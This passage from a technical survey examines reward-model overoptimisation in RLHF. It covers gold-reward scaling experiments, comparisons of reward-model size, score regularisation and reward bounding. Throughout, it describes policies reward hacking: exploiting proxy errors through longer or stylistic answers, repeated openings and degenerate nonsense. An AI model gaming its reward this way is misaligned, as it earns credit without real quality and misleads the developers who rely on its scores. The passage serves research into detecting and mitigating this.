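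The data also shift as the policy changes, which makes the reward model's errors "decision-dependent" (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the total error with separate terms for this shift, the limited number of samples, and the clipping of the estimated KL divergence. Such a bound can help developers decide whether to spend their budget on prompts, responses or preference data, but it does not predict the step at which a particular run will start to deteriorate. The theorems on heavy tails, χ² penalties and reward variance all assume a fixed reward model, whereas developers can collect new comparisons during a run and retrain the model, which changes its errors while the policy is still adapting to the old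 ones.

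## Experiments with a simulated true reward

To find when training starts to reduce true quality, researchers need to measure that quality many times during a run. Human judgements are expensive here because nearby points in a run differ only slightly, and detecting the difference takes many comparisons. Most controlled experiments on overoptimisation therefore use a gold reward instead, usually the score of a larger reward model.

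### The design

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their "gold" model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. A policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. The researchers trained a smaller reward model, called the proxy, on these comparisons. They then optimised against the proxy's scores and recorded the gold model's scores for the same answers.

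The proxy is meant to represent an ordinary reward model, and the gold model the people whose judgement it learns. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defends this analogy on grounds of scale, because the small proxy has to imitate a much more capable gold model, just as a large production reward model has to imitate human judgement.

Gao and colleagues labelled 100,000 pairs, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters. Because reward scores have no fixed zero, the researchers shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

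They optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. Best-of-n sampling has the policy write n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives 5.9 and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.

### The fitted curves

The formulas use d, the square root of the KL divergence. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had already found that the reward model's score rises roughly linearly with d for much of a run. Their explanation is that doubling a small change to the policy doubles the gain in score but quadruples the KL divergence.

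With R for the gold reward, Gao and colleagues fitted

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d).

The two methods have separate fitted values of α and β. (This β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty.) In both formulas, α controls the rise and β controls the bend that eventually turns the rise into a fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its prediction at n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right at the start of a run. They chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

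For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks where its slope, α − β · log d − β, equals zero. This happens at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is β times d. The table shows the peak for α = 0.6 and two values of β. All three values are invented.

| KL divergence | d | Gold reward, β = 0.20 | Gold reward, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
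| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| 225 | 15.0 | 0.88 | −1.16 |

When β increases from 0.20 to 0.25, the KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks falls from about 55 to about 16, and the peak reward is a third lower. Runs with these two values are hard to tell apart up to a KL divergence of 4, so a developer would get little early warning of which curve a run was on.

The formula also implies that every such curve has the same shape once it is rescaled to its own peak. A run that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence achieves 85% of the maximum gain. One that continues to four times the peak's KL divergence ends with 61%, and at about 7.4 times no gain remains. If the formula holds, stopping somewhat too early sacrifices much less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor.

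Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the proxy's score well, although that is the only score available in a real run.

### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. The true reward therefore rose in much the same way at first in every run, but with a larger proxy it peaked later and at a higher value.

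Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients as two kinds of error. The first is noise independent of true quality, which slows the rise of the gold reward but doesn't reverse it, like the normally distributed errors described earlier. The second occurs on answers unlike the proxy's training data, where the proxy and gold rewards are less closely linked. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to this second kind, so they interpret the decline in β as growing robustness. This is reasonable, but they inferred the two kinds of error from the curves and didn't measure them separately.

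More preference data also raised the gold reward and narrowed its gap to the proxy's score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons lowered the loss more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, whereas one pass through 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

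They suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size or amount of data. Developers could then predict robustness from the loss, without a training run. Their best-of-n results supported this only weakly. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) casts doubt on it with a theoretical analysis, which finds that accuracy among the highest-scoring answers matters far more than accuracy elsewhere. A proxy that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly soon comes close to the ideal curve, while one that errs at the top gives results that are acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse. The average loss over all comparisons hardly differs between these two proxies.

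Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and size mattered less than they had expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with the KL penalty as without it, so the penalty acted like early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

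KL divergence is also a poor basis for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, and the gold reward peaked at a different point for each method. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold reward was plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Two reward models from the same human data

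A few months before the gold-model experiments, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested robustness with real human preferences. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy with PPO against the first (the "train" model) and used the second (the "test" model) only to score the policy. They did this at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The KL penalty was almost irrelevant, because its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward.

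The two reward models agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the train model's scores began to exceed the test model's. Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly on the largest.

A gap of this kind shows that the policy is gaining score from quirks in one half of the data. The answers may still be improving, since both scores can be rising despite the gap. Agreement between the scores doesn't guarantee improvement either. If the raters tended to favour confident answers, both halves would contain that preference, and both reward models would reward the policy for sounding more certain. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. Developers can apply the method to their own data without a larger model, but they have to train each reward model on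 half as many comparisons.

Some of the runs also became unstable, and Bai and colleagues cut them short. Smaller policies were generally harder to stabilise. Bai and colleagues think this is probably because models with 52 billion parameters had written almost all the answers in the preference data, so a small policy's answers were unfamiliar to the reward model from the first step. If they are right, the reward model's training data contributed to the instability, but they did not test this explanation, and small policies may be fragile for other reasons.

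### Which findings have held up

The gold reward has also risen and then fallen with newer models and algorithms. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarise posts, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed while the proxy's score kept rising.

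In the same experiments, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's latest answers fell towards 50%, which is no better than guessing, and more and more answers had an advantage with the wrong sign. This is direct evidence from training runs that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data.

Final results vary widely between runs, even with the same algorithm. The table shows how often the gold model ranked the policy's answers above human-written ones in four of the experiments.

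| Policy and task | Before Dr.GRPO | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, general instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, general instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% |

Best-of-n sampling can go wrong even when n is fairly small. In *APLOT* (2025), a paper on training reward models, several of the reward models compared stopped improving the gold reward, or began to lower it, once the KL divergence passed 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 19 answers.

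The evidence supports a smooth hump-shaped curve, but it doesn't establish that the formula needs a logarithm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to direct preference optimisation and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. *RePO* (2025) got a good fit after replacing KL divergence with the average reward margin between preferred and rejected answers.

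Larger reward models have mostly continued to help. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with online direct preference optimisation, in which the policy writes two stories, a language model judge picks one, and the update favours the winner. The judges had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the results. Larger judges generally led to stories that the gold judge rated higher, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. The trend was less regular for judges that reasoned before giving a verdict.

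Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since reported one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward achievable with a proxy grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

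Their theory explains why the growth is so slow. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the best of N answers lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the achievable gain grows only as √(log M). By a similar argument, the gain cannot exceed √2 · d standard deviations, which matches the early rise in the older curves. On the fitted line, repeating the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. These results are based on best-of-n sampling and on reweighting a fixed set of answers, and they have not been tested in a training run.

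In Ono and colleagues' training runs, the proxy reward model overfitted when trained on more than a million comparisons, and the policies got worse.

The finding about policy size looks the least certain. With judges that reasoned first, Raychev and colleagues saw the largest policy peak at about step 130 of 460, the next largest at about step 320 and the two smallest near the end. With judges that answered without reasoning, larger policies did better. Raychev and colleagues measured training in steps and Gao and colleagues measured it in KL divergence, so the two results may be compatible if larger policies move further per step. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, though, the larger policy had moved less after the same number of steps.

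Later results on the KL penalty fit the comparison with early stopping. Raychev and colleagues got their highest gold ratings with the weakest penalty they tried, but the gold rating was still improving during the training they studied. Ono and colleagues trained for much longer and saw the gold reward collapse when the penalty was very weak. Holding the policy back is therefore harmful before the gold reward peaks and helpful afterwards. Changing the optimiser can also alter the curve itself. Ono and colleagues modified theirs to give less weight to answers whose advantage could easily change sign, and their policy finished with a higher gold reward than the ordinary run's peak.

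### How well a gold model stands in for people

Scoring answers with a gold model costs less than collecting human ratings, so researchers can score thousands of answers at every step and repeat a run with one thing changed. They can also locate the peak in the gold score more precisely than they could with human ratings. Most proposed remedies, including ensembles of reward models, were therefore first tested this way. But the gold model is also a trained network, and its scores are sometimes wrong.

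The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) picked the preferred answer 75.2% of the time on held-out human preferences. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with 79% of the preferences that they derived from votes on Reddit stories. Some of the disagreement is noise in the human choices, which no model could predict. A bigger problem is that both figures describe ordinary text, while the experiments rely on the gold model to judge text that a policy has optimised.

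Gao and colleagues give a small example of the problem. They asked a policy the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When they sampled 10 answers, the proxy gave its highest score to the correct answer, "A sponge". When they sampled 30,000, the highest-scoring answer was a sentence about potholes damaging passing vehicles. The proxy scored the pothole answer at 0.95 and the sponge at 0.23. The gold model also scored the pothole answer higher, at 0.55 against 0.48, so this mistake appears as an improvement on the gold curve.

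Shared blind spots are most likely when the proxy and the gold model have the same origins. All the models in Raychev and colleagues' main experiments belong to the Qwen3 family. In one of their highly rated runs, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, and the gold judge evidently did not penalize the repetition. They also asked a larger Qwen3 model to compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. Based on the gold ratings, the policies whose judges answered at once should have won about 69% of comparisons with small judges and 82% with large ones. In the larger model's comparisons, they won 17 out of 40 and 25 out of 40. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that part of the lead was specific to the gold judge's ratings.

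The labels in the original experiment were also unrealistically clean, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled better, even if the margin was tiny. Aouad and colleagues repeated some of their tests with labels drawn at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them. The slow growth with data remained, though the fit was a little looser. More data averages out random reversals but not people's systematic mistakes, such as choosing an answer that only looks correct. A gold model trained on people's choices will have learned some of these mistakes.

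In real training, a policy can exploit both the gap between the reward model and the raters' choices and the gap between those choices and what people want. The gold design captures only the first gap, so it probably understates the total harm. The very small proxies in some experiments may bias the results in the opposite direction by making the first gap larger than it would be in practice. The location of a peak in these studies is therefore a poor guide to when developers should stop their own runs, and comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers.

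Researchers rarely check a reward model's scores against human judgments of the policy. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to versions of a policy saved at different points in training. The later versions were clearly better, but by much less than the reward model's scores predicted. A good part of the discrepancy arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts on which the reward model had scored the policy.

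## Experiments on reward-model size and the scale of its scores

In the gold-model experiments, larger proxy reward models worked better, but most had no more than a few billion parameters. NVIDIA has since compared reward models of up to 72 billion parameters in ordinary RLHF runs. It also tried to stabilize the runs by bounding the rewards, which other researchers have studied separately. A larger reward model should make fewer errors, and bounding its scores should limit the damage from each error.

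### Reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters

*Nemotron-Cascade* trained reward models from four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on the same 82,000 comparisons. Just over half of these came from the public HelpSteer datasets. For some of the others, a language model slightly altered the question. A stronger model's answer to the altered question was marked as rejected, and a weaker model's answer to the original question was marked as preferred, so a reward model cannot rank these pairs by fluency alone.

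On RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons for testing reward models, accuracy rose from 92.0% with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% with 72 billion, which is about 40% fewer errors. The smaller models tended to judge an answer's style more than its overall quality. The starting model also mattered. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached only 91.7% in its better mode, compared with 93.2% for the Qwen2.5 model of the same size.

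The developers then trained one policy, the 7-billion-parameter AceReason-Nemotron-1.0, against reward models of different sizes, using the same GRPO recipe with no KL penalty each time. They measured the results on ArenaHard, which has a plain score and a style-controlled score that corrects for features such as length. The 72B reward model produced the best style-controlled score. With the 7B reward model, the plain score was much higher than the style-controlled one, which the developers interpret as reward hacking.

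The training curves support that reading. With the 7B reward model, the reward tended to rise as the policy's answers got longer, whereas answer lengths stayed much steadier with the 72B model. The policy trained against the 72B model also scored about 3% higher on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but programming results differed by less than 1%.

This experiment is the most direct test of size with large reward models, because the policy and the recipe stayed the same and the developers observed the runs themselves. The style-controlled score also improved, which matters because steady answer length alone can be a misleading sign of stability. The developers conclude that larger reward models handle unfamiliar answers better, but the evidence for this mechanism is weaker, because they infer it from answer lengths and benchmark scores rather than from the reward models' accuracy on the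 policy's later answers. They also note that RLHF itself adds variance, so small differences between neighbouring sizes may not be meaningful.

### Prompts outside the reward model's data

The developers also protected these runs by training the policies only on prompts from the preference data. They had found that prompts unlike those often made RLHF unstable or led to collapse, which they blame on inaccurate scores. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, where a program can check answers more reliably than a reward model can. In an early experiment that kept the mathematics prompts, performance on AIME 2025 dropped by 2%.

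The collapses occurred during development, not in a controlled comparison, so it is hard to tell how unfamiliar a prompt must be to cause one. It is also unclear whether the 72B model handles unfamiliar prompts better than the 7B model does, because the 72B model's stable runs show only that it worked well on familiar prompts.

The reward model can receive unfamiliar inputs even when the prompts are familiar. The policy reasons before it answers, and the reward model normally scores only the final answer. If the policy reached the limit of 12,000 tokens while still reasoning, the developers sent the reward model the whole unfinished text. The reward model had not been trained on such text and typically gave it a low score, which encouraged the policy to reason more briefly. This was lucky, because a reward model that overrated unfinished reasoning would have taught the policy to keep reasoning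 until it reached the limit.

### Prolonging runs with the smaller reward model

Early runs against the 7B reward model tended to collapse, and the developers describe three remedies. They added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. They switched from a token-level loss, which gives long answers more weight, to a sequence-level loss, which weights every answer equally. They also reshaped the rewards by subtracting the group's mean, dividing by its standard deviation and applying tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

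| Training against the 7B reward model, always with the KL penalty | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level loss | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| Sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| Sequence-level loss and bounded rewards | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

The developers counted stable steps up to the point where they saved the best version of each policy, so the collapses came later. All three runs used the KL penalty, so the improvement came from the other two changes, and the table cannot show what the penalty contributed.

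The longest run had mixed results. Bounding the rewards added 400 steps and raised the plain ArenaHard score by two points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.84 points and the AIME score by two. The additional training seems to have improved the style of the answers more than their substance. Bounding did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's bias toward style.

With the 72B reward model, the developers compared a run that used all three remedies with a run that used none. The best version came at step 500 with the remedies and at step 600 without them. The version trained without them did slightly better on ArenaHard (91.04 against 90.03), on ArenaHard with style control (89.37 against 89.11) and on AIME 2025 (75.03 against 73.80). The developers conclude that the remedies are worth using only when a run shows signs of instability.

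That advice is sensible, but the two sets of runs do not isolate the effect of reward-model size because they trained different policies. The runs with the 7B reward model trained AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, while the runs with the 72B model trained a newer 8B policy that already scored 70 on ArenaHard before RLHF. The newer policy might have been easier to train with any reward model. Step counts do not resolve whether size helped either, since the best versions of the policy trained with the 72B model came after fewer steps than the best one trained with the 7B model. The study that used one policy throughout is better evidence that size helps.

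### A stable run that lost an ability

The developers used the 72B reward model, without a KL penalty or bounded rewards, to train three policies for release. ArenaHard scores rose by 16 to 20 points, and mathematics and programming improved too. But all three policies scored much worse on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether answers obey precise instructions, such as a word limit.

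| Policy | IFEval before RLHF | IFEval after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, always reasons first | 66.3 | 45.5 |
| 8B, with or without reasoning | 70.8 | 50.1 |
| 14B, always reasons first | 69.8 | 56.2 |

The developers think IFEval scores fell because the RLHF prompts resembled the IFEval prompts and the reward model favoured qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict instructions. For example, a 320-word answer may be more helpful than a 300-word one, but it still breaks a 300-word limit. The run would have looked healthy to anyone tracking only reward, length and ArenaHard. A later training stage, with rewards from a program that checks whether answers follow the instructions, raised the IFEval scores above their earlier level.

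*Nemotron-Cascade 2* reversed the order, training instruction-following first and RLHF later. It also used a much larger reward model, which compares answers in writing, and still trained without a KL penalty. RLHF then had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores. This result fits the developers' earlier suggestion that a stronger reward model might solve the problem. However, they also changed the starting model, the data and the order of training, so the reward model may not fully explain the improvement.

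### Why Bradley–Terry training spreads the scores

Developers bound rewards because Bradley–Terry training can keep widening the gaps between scores. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace where in the network the widening happens. They write the score as

r = ‖w‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ,

where h is the list of numbers that the network computes for a prompt and response, w is the list of weights in the final layer, and ψ is the angle between them. The double bars denote the norm, or length, of a list treated as a vector.

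Training can raise the preferred response's lead by changing w or h, but w hardly grows. For each pair, the size of its update is proportional to

σ(−lead) · ‖h(preferred) − h(rejected)‖.

At the start of training, the two h vectors are close together, so the second factor is small. Once training has separated them, the lead is large and the first factor is small (0.047 at a lead of three points, for example). The norm of w started near 1 and stayed there in every model Hong and colleagues examined.

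Most of the widening therefore happens in h. During training, the distance between the preferred and rejected vectors grew and varied more from pair to pair, with a long tail of very large values. Hong and colleagues argue that this spread is the main reason reward models fail on unfamiliar text. If an unusual response produces a large h, its score can be extreme whatever its quality. Ordinary classifiers become overconfident in a similar way when their outputs grow too large.

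The experiments compared several training losses to test the idea. A loss that widened the gaps further produced worse reward models than plain Bradley–Terry training in every test. A loss that stops widening a gap once it reaches a fixed margin sometimes did better than Bradley–Terry training. Dividing out the size of the scores completely gave the worst results, so the norm of h must carry some useful information about quality.

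### The sum-to-zero penalty

Hong and colleagues' own remedy is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. During training of the reward model, it adds

λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²

to the Bradley–Terry loss, with λ usually set to 0.001. It makes the spread of the norms smaller, and they explain this by saying that the penalty pulls each extreme score back in proportion to its size.

The formula does not quite do that, because its derivative depends only on the batch average, so the penalty pushes every score in a batch equally. A pair with scores of +50 and −50 averages zero and adds nothing to the penalty. Over random batches of n pairs, the expected penalty is λ(μ² + σ²/n), where μ is the overall average score and σ² is the variance of the pairs' midpoints. It therefore discourages differences in the average score between prompts, such as two extra points for every answer about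 cooking, which the Bradley–Terry loss cannot detect. The spread of the norms did shrink in the experiments, but the reason is less certain than the paper suggests.

They trained the reward models on answers to UltraFeedback prompts from 17 language models, with ArmoRM's scores as the gold labels. They then tested the reward models on four kinds of comparison, using either the training prompts or new ones, and answers from either the same 17 language models or four new ones. The table shows how often reward models based on Qwen2.5-3B ordered two answers correctly. The last three rows are converted from Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

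| Test | Plain Bradley–Terry | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, same language models | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New prompts, same language models | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Same prompts, new language models | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| New prompts, new language models | 79.4% | 80.5% |

Testing with new language models lowered accuracy by about six points, while testing with new prompts made almost no difference. The new prompts came from the same dataset as the old ones and were probably similar in kind, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict NVIDIA's experience. The tests with new language models are more relevant to online training, because a policy's style changes as it learns. In these tests, the penalty recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy.

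Raising λ to 0.01 in a larger reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, produced a trade-off on RM-Bench, a benchmark that grades comparisons by difficulty. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but accuracy on the easy pairs fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy hardly changed. These results all come from fixed data, so they don't directly measure stability.

### Training policies against the regularised reward model

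Hong and colleagues also used RLOO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against the 3B reward models from the table, with ArmoRM's score as the gold reward. The score from the reward model used in training rose in both runs. The gold reward stagnated in the second half of the run with the plain reward model but kept rising with the regularised one, so the regularised model delayed the point at which its score and the gold reward diverged. KL divergence also jumped at the start of the run with the plain reward model, while the other run progressed more smoothly.

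For a more realistic test, they trained another Qwen policy of the same size against 8-billion-parameter reward models. They evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with a baseline's and adjusts the win rate for answer length.

| Policy | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained with the plain reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
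| Trained with the regularised reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

For the regularised run, the paper's summary reports answers 40% shorter, measured against the policy before RLHF, and a 7% gain in win rate, measured against the plain run. The 7% is a relative gain, from 8.41% to 9.02%, or about 0.6 percentage points. The reduction in length is therefore the more impressive result, but the penalty may not be its only cause, because the plain reward model was a public one that another team had trained.

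### Replacing the score with a win probability

Developers can also adjust the reward model's scores before the policy trains on them, without changing the model itself. The simplest adjustment is centring, which subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This removes any offset that the reward model adds to the scores of all answers to that prompt, but it does not limit very high scores.

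Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, centre the scores and then bound them. Their method, Preference As Reward, pays the policy

σ(r(policy's answer) − r(reference answer)).

The reference answer comes from the starting model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this reward is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. By default the method averages over ten reference answers, though one worked about as well. Using no reference answers worked much worse, probably because raw scores have no fixed zero and may start on a flat part of the formula's curve.

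The sigmoid limits late gains because its slope falls as the lead grows. The table shows how much one more point of score adds to the reward, and how large a rise in KL divergence that gain can offset with a penalty coefficient of 0.005, the value in Fu and colleagues' runs.

| Current lead over the reference answer | Added reward for one more point | KL divergence it offsets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 46 |
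| 3 | 0.029 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 0.0016 | 0.3 |
| Any lead, with raw scores | 1 | 200 |

A bounded reward thus gives the same KL penalty more weight relative to the reward as training goes on. The bound does not change the ranking of the answers, so an overrated answer that scores highest still gets the highest reward. With no penalty and unlimited training, the policy would have the same incentive to find that answer. The bound postpones reward hacking, and Fu and colleagues accept that hacking is unavoidable if training continues long enough.

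They also bound rewards to help the extra network that PPO trains to predict rewards. Very large rewards make this network's task harder, and its errors distort the advantages, which makes the policy change too abruptly. In their runs, the network's loss was much steadier with bounded rewards.

Their two theorems add less evidence. One bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ sets how much later rewards count, but their experiments set γ to 1, which makes the bound infinite. The other shows that using a win probability as the reward creates less noise than randomly drawing a win or loss with that probability and rewarding only wins. This theorem compares only ways of giving the same average reward, so it does not show that a win probability is better than the raw score.

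### What happened over two epochs

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback and compared several methods. DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's answers against those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for two versions of each policy, the one that did best on a separate test set and the one after one epoch (one pass through the prompts).

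| Method | Best version | After one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around the running mean | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| Reward model trained with a penalty on squared scores | 69.4% | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 72.2% | 47.6% |
| Reward model made by averaging the weights of five others | 70.0% | 60.7% |
| Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores so far | 69.0% | 67.0% |
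| Preference As Reward | 69.4% | 70.8% |

The methods' best policies were about equally good, including plain PPO's, but the methods differed in how long they kept that quality during training. By the end of the epoch, plain PPO's policy was writing nonsense. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". Over two epochs, the policies trained with rescaling and with averaged weights also got worse, but the one trained with Preference As Reward kept its high win rate. Preference As Reward did not produce a better policy at its peak, so its practical benefit is that it gives more time to stop a run safely.

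Plain clipping probably failed because its limits followed the running mean, so they rose along with the scores they were meant to restrain. Preference As Reward compares every score with the starting model's answers, which stay the same. The log-sigmoid also has a fixed upper limit but no lower one, and it was only partly successful.

The squared-score penalty pulls each score toward zero in proportion to its size, which is what Hong and colleagues say their own penalty does. Yet the policy trained with the squared-score penalty collapsed completely. Penalising large scores while training the reward model evidently does not guarantee stability, at least with this coefficient and with PPO.

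The reward model's win probabilities matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to about 80%, which corresponds to a score lead of 1.4 points. Beyond that, the actual win rate fell suddenly. Several methods began to fail when the average score reached about 6. The sigmoid helps because it adds little reward for raising the score further where the reward model is least reliable. But Fu and colleagues used a small reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly, so a better one might remain reliable at higher scores.

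The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes ways to bound the rewards from models that score every step of a solution. One method caps the reward, and another limits how much it can change between adjacent steps. Without such limits, a policy can collect extra reward by repeating itself or adding unnecessary steps.

### What a bound repairs under GRPO

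GRPO standardises the rewards in each group, so multiplying all the scores by a constant or adding a constant to them has no effect. Bounding the scores can still matter, but the effect depends on whether the bound comes before or after standardisation. In the earlier group of four answers, the correct scores were 8, 4, 4 and 5, but the reward model wrongly gave the last answer 20. The table compares three treatments of the scores containing this error. In the last row, the reference answer has a score of 5.

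| Treatment | First answer, the best | Second | Third | Fourth, overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.76 | +1.68 |
| Standardise, then apply tanh | −0.15 | −0.64 | −0.64 | +0.93 |
| Apply the sigmoid to the lead, then standardise | +0.93 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.07 |

Applying tanh after standardising reduces the overrated answer's advantage from 1.68 to 0.93. Because tanh never changes the sign of a number, the update still makes that answer more likely and the best answer slightly less likely. Tanh also shrinks advantages that are based on correct scores. With the correct scores, the best answer would have had an advantage of 1.68, and tanh would have reduced that to 0.93 as well.

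*Nemotron-Cascade*'s reshaping uses this order. GRPO normally standardises the rewards it receives, and if it does so again after the tanh, the overrated answer's advantage rises back to 1.65. The reshaping then hardly limits how strongly the update favours that answer. The four answers' rewards are somewhat closer together than before, which may explain part of the benefit, but the effect in a single group is modest.

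Applying the sigmoid first helps more. It turns the overrated answer's lead of 15 points into a reward of almost 1, and the best answer's lead of three points into 0.95. Training now strongly reinforces the best answer, as it should. It also strongly reinforces the overrated answer, because the sigmoid limits the error's effect on the rest of the group but doesn't correct the error itself.

This order has a drawback later in training. Suppose four answers score 5, 5.5, 6 and 7 points above the reference answer. The sigmoid turns these leads into rewards between 0.993 and 0.999, so under PPO there would be almost nothing left to gain. GRPO removes this restraint on late gains because it divides by the rewards' tiny standard deviation, which produces advantages from −1.48 to +1.23, about as large as those from the raw scores.

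That may be why Preference As Reward was only slightly better than the raw scores in Fu and colleagues' GRPO run. They saw no reward hacking with GRPO even with the raw scores, which they attribute to the absence of PPO's extra network. But GRPO is not always stable, since NVIDIA's GRPO runs with the 7B reward model were prone to collapse.

### Comparing reward models on an equal scale

Fu and colleagues compared raw and bounded scores from the same reward model, so the bound alone explains the longer period of good performance. NVIDIA's study of one policy provides similarly clear evidence about reward-model size, because it used GRPO without a KL penalty, and multiplying a reward model's scores by a constant would not have changed the run. The larger model's benefit must therefore come from how it ranks and spaces the answers rather than from the overall scale of its scores.

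Hong and colleagues' training runs are harder to interpret because RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation of the scores, and both runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05. If the regularised reward model's scores were less spread out, the same coefficient would have kept the policy trained on it closer to the reference model. Some of the smoother progress, and perhaps some of the reduction in length, could therefore come from a stronger KL penalty relative to the scores instead of a more accurate reward model.

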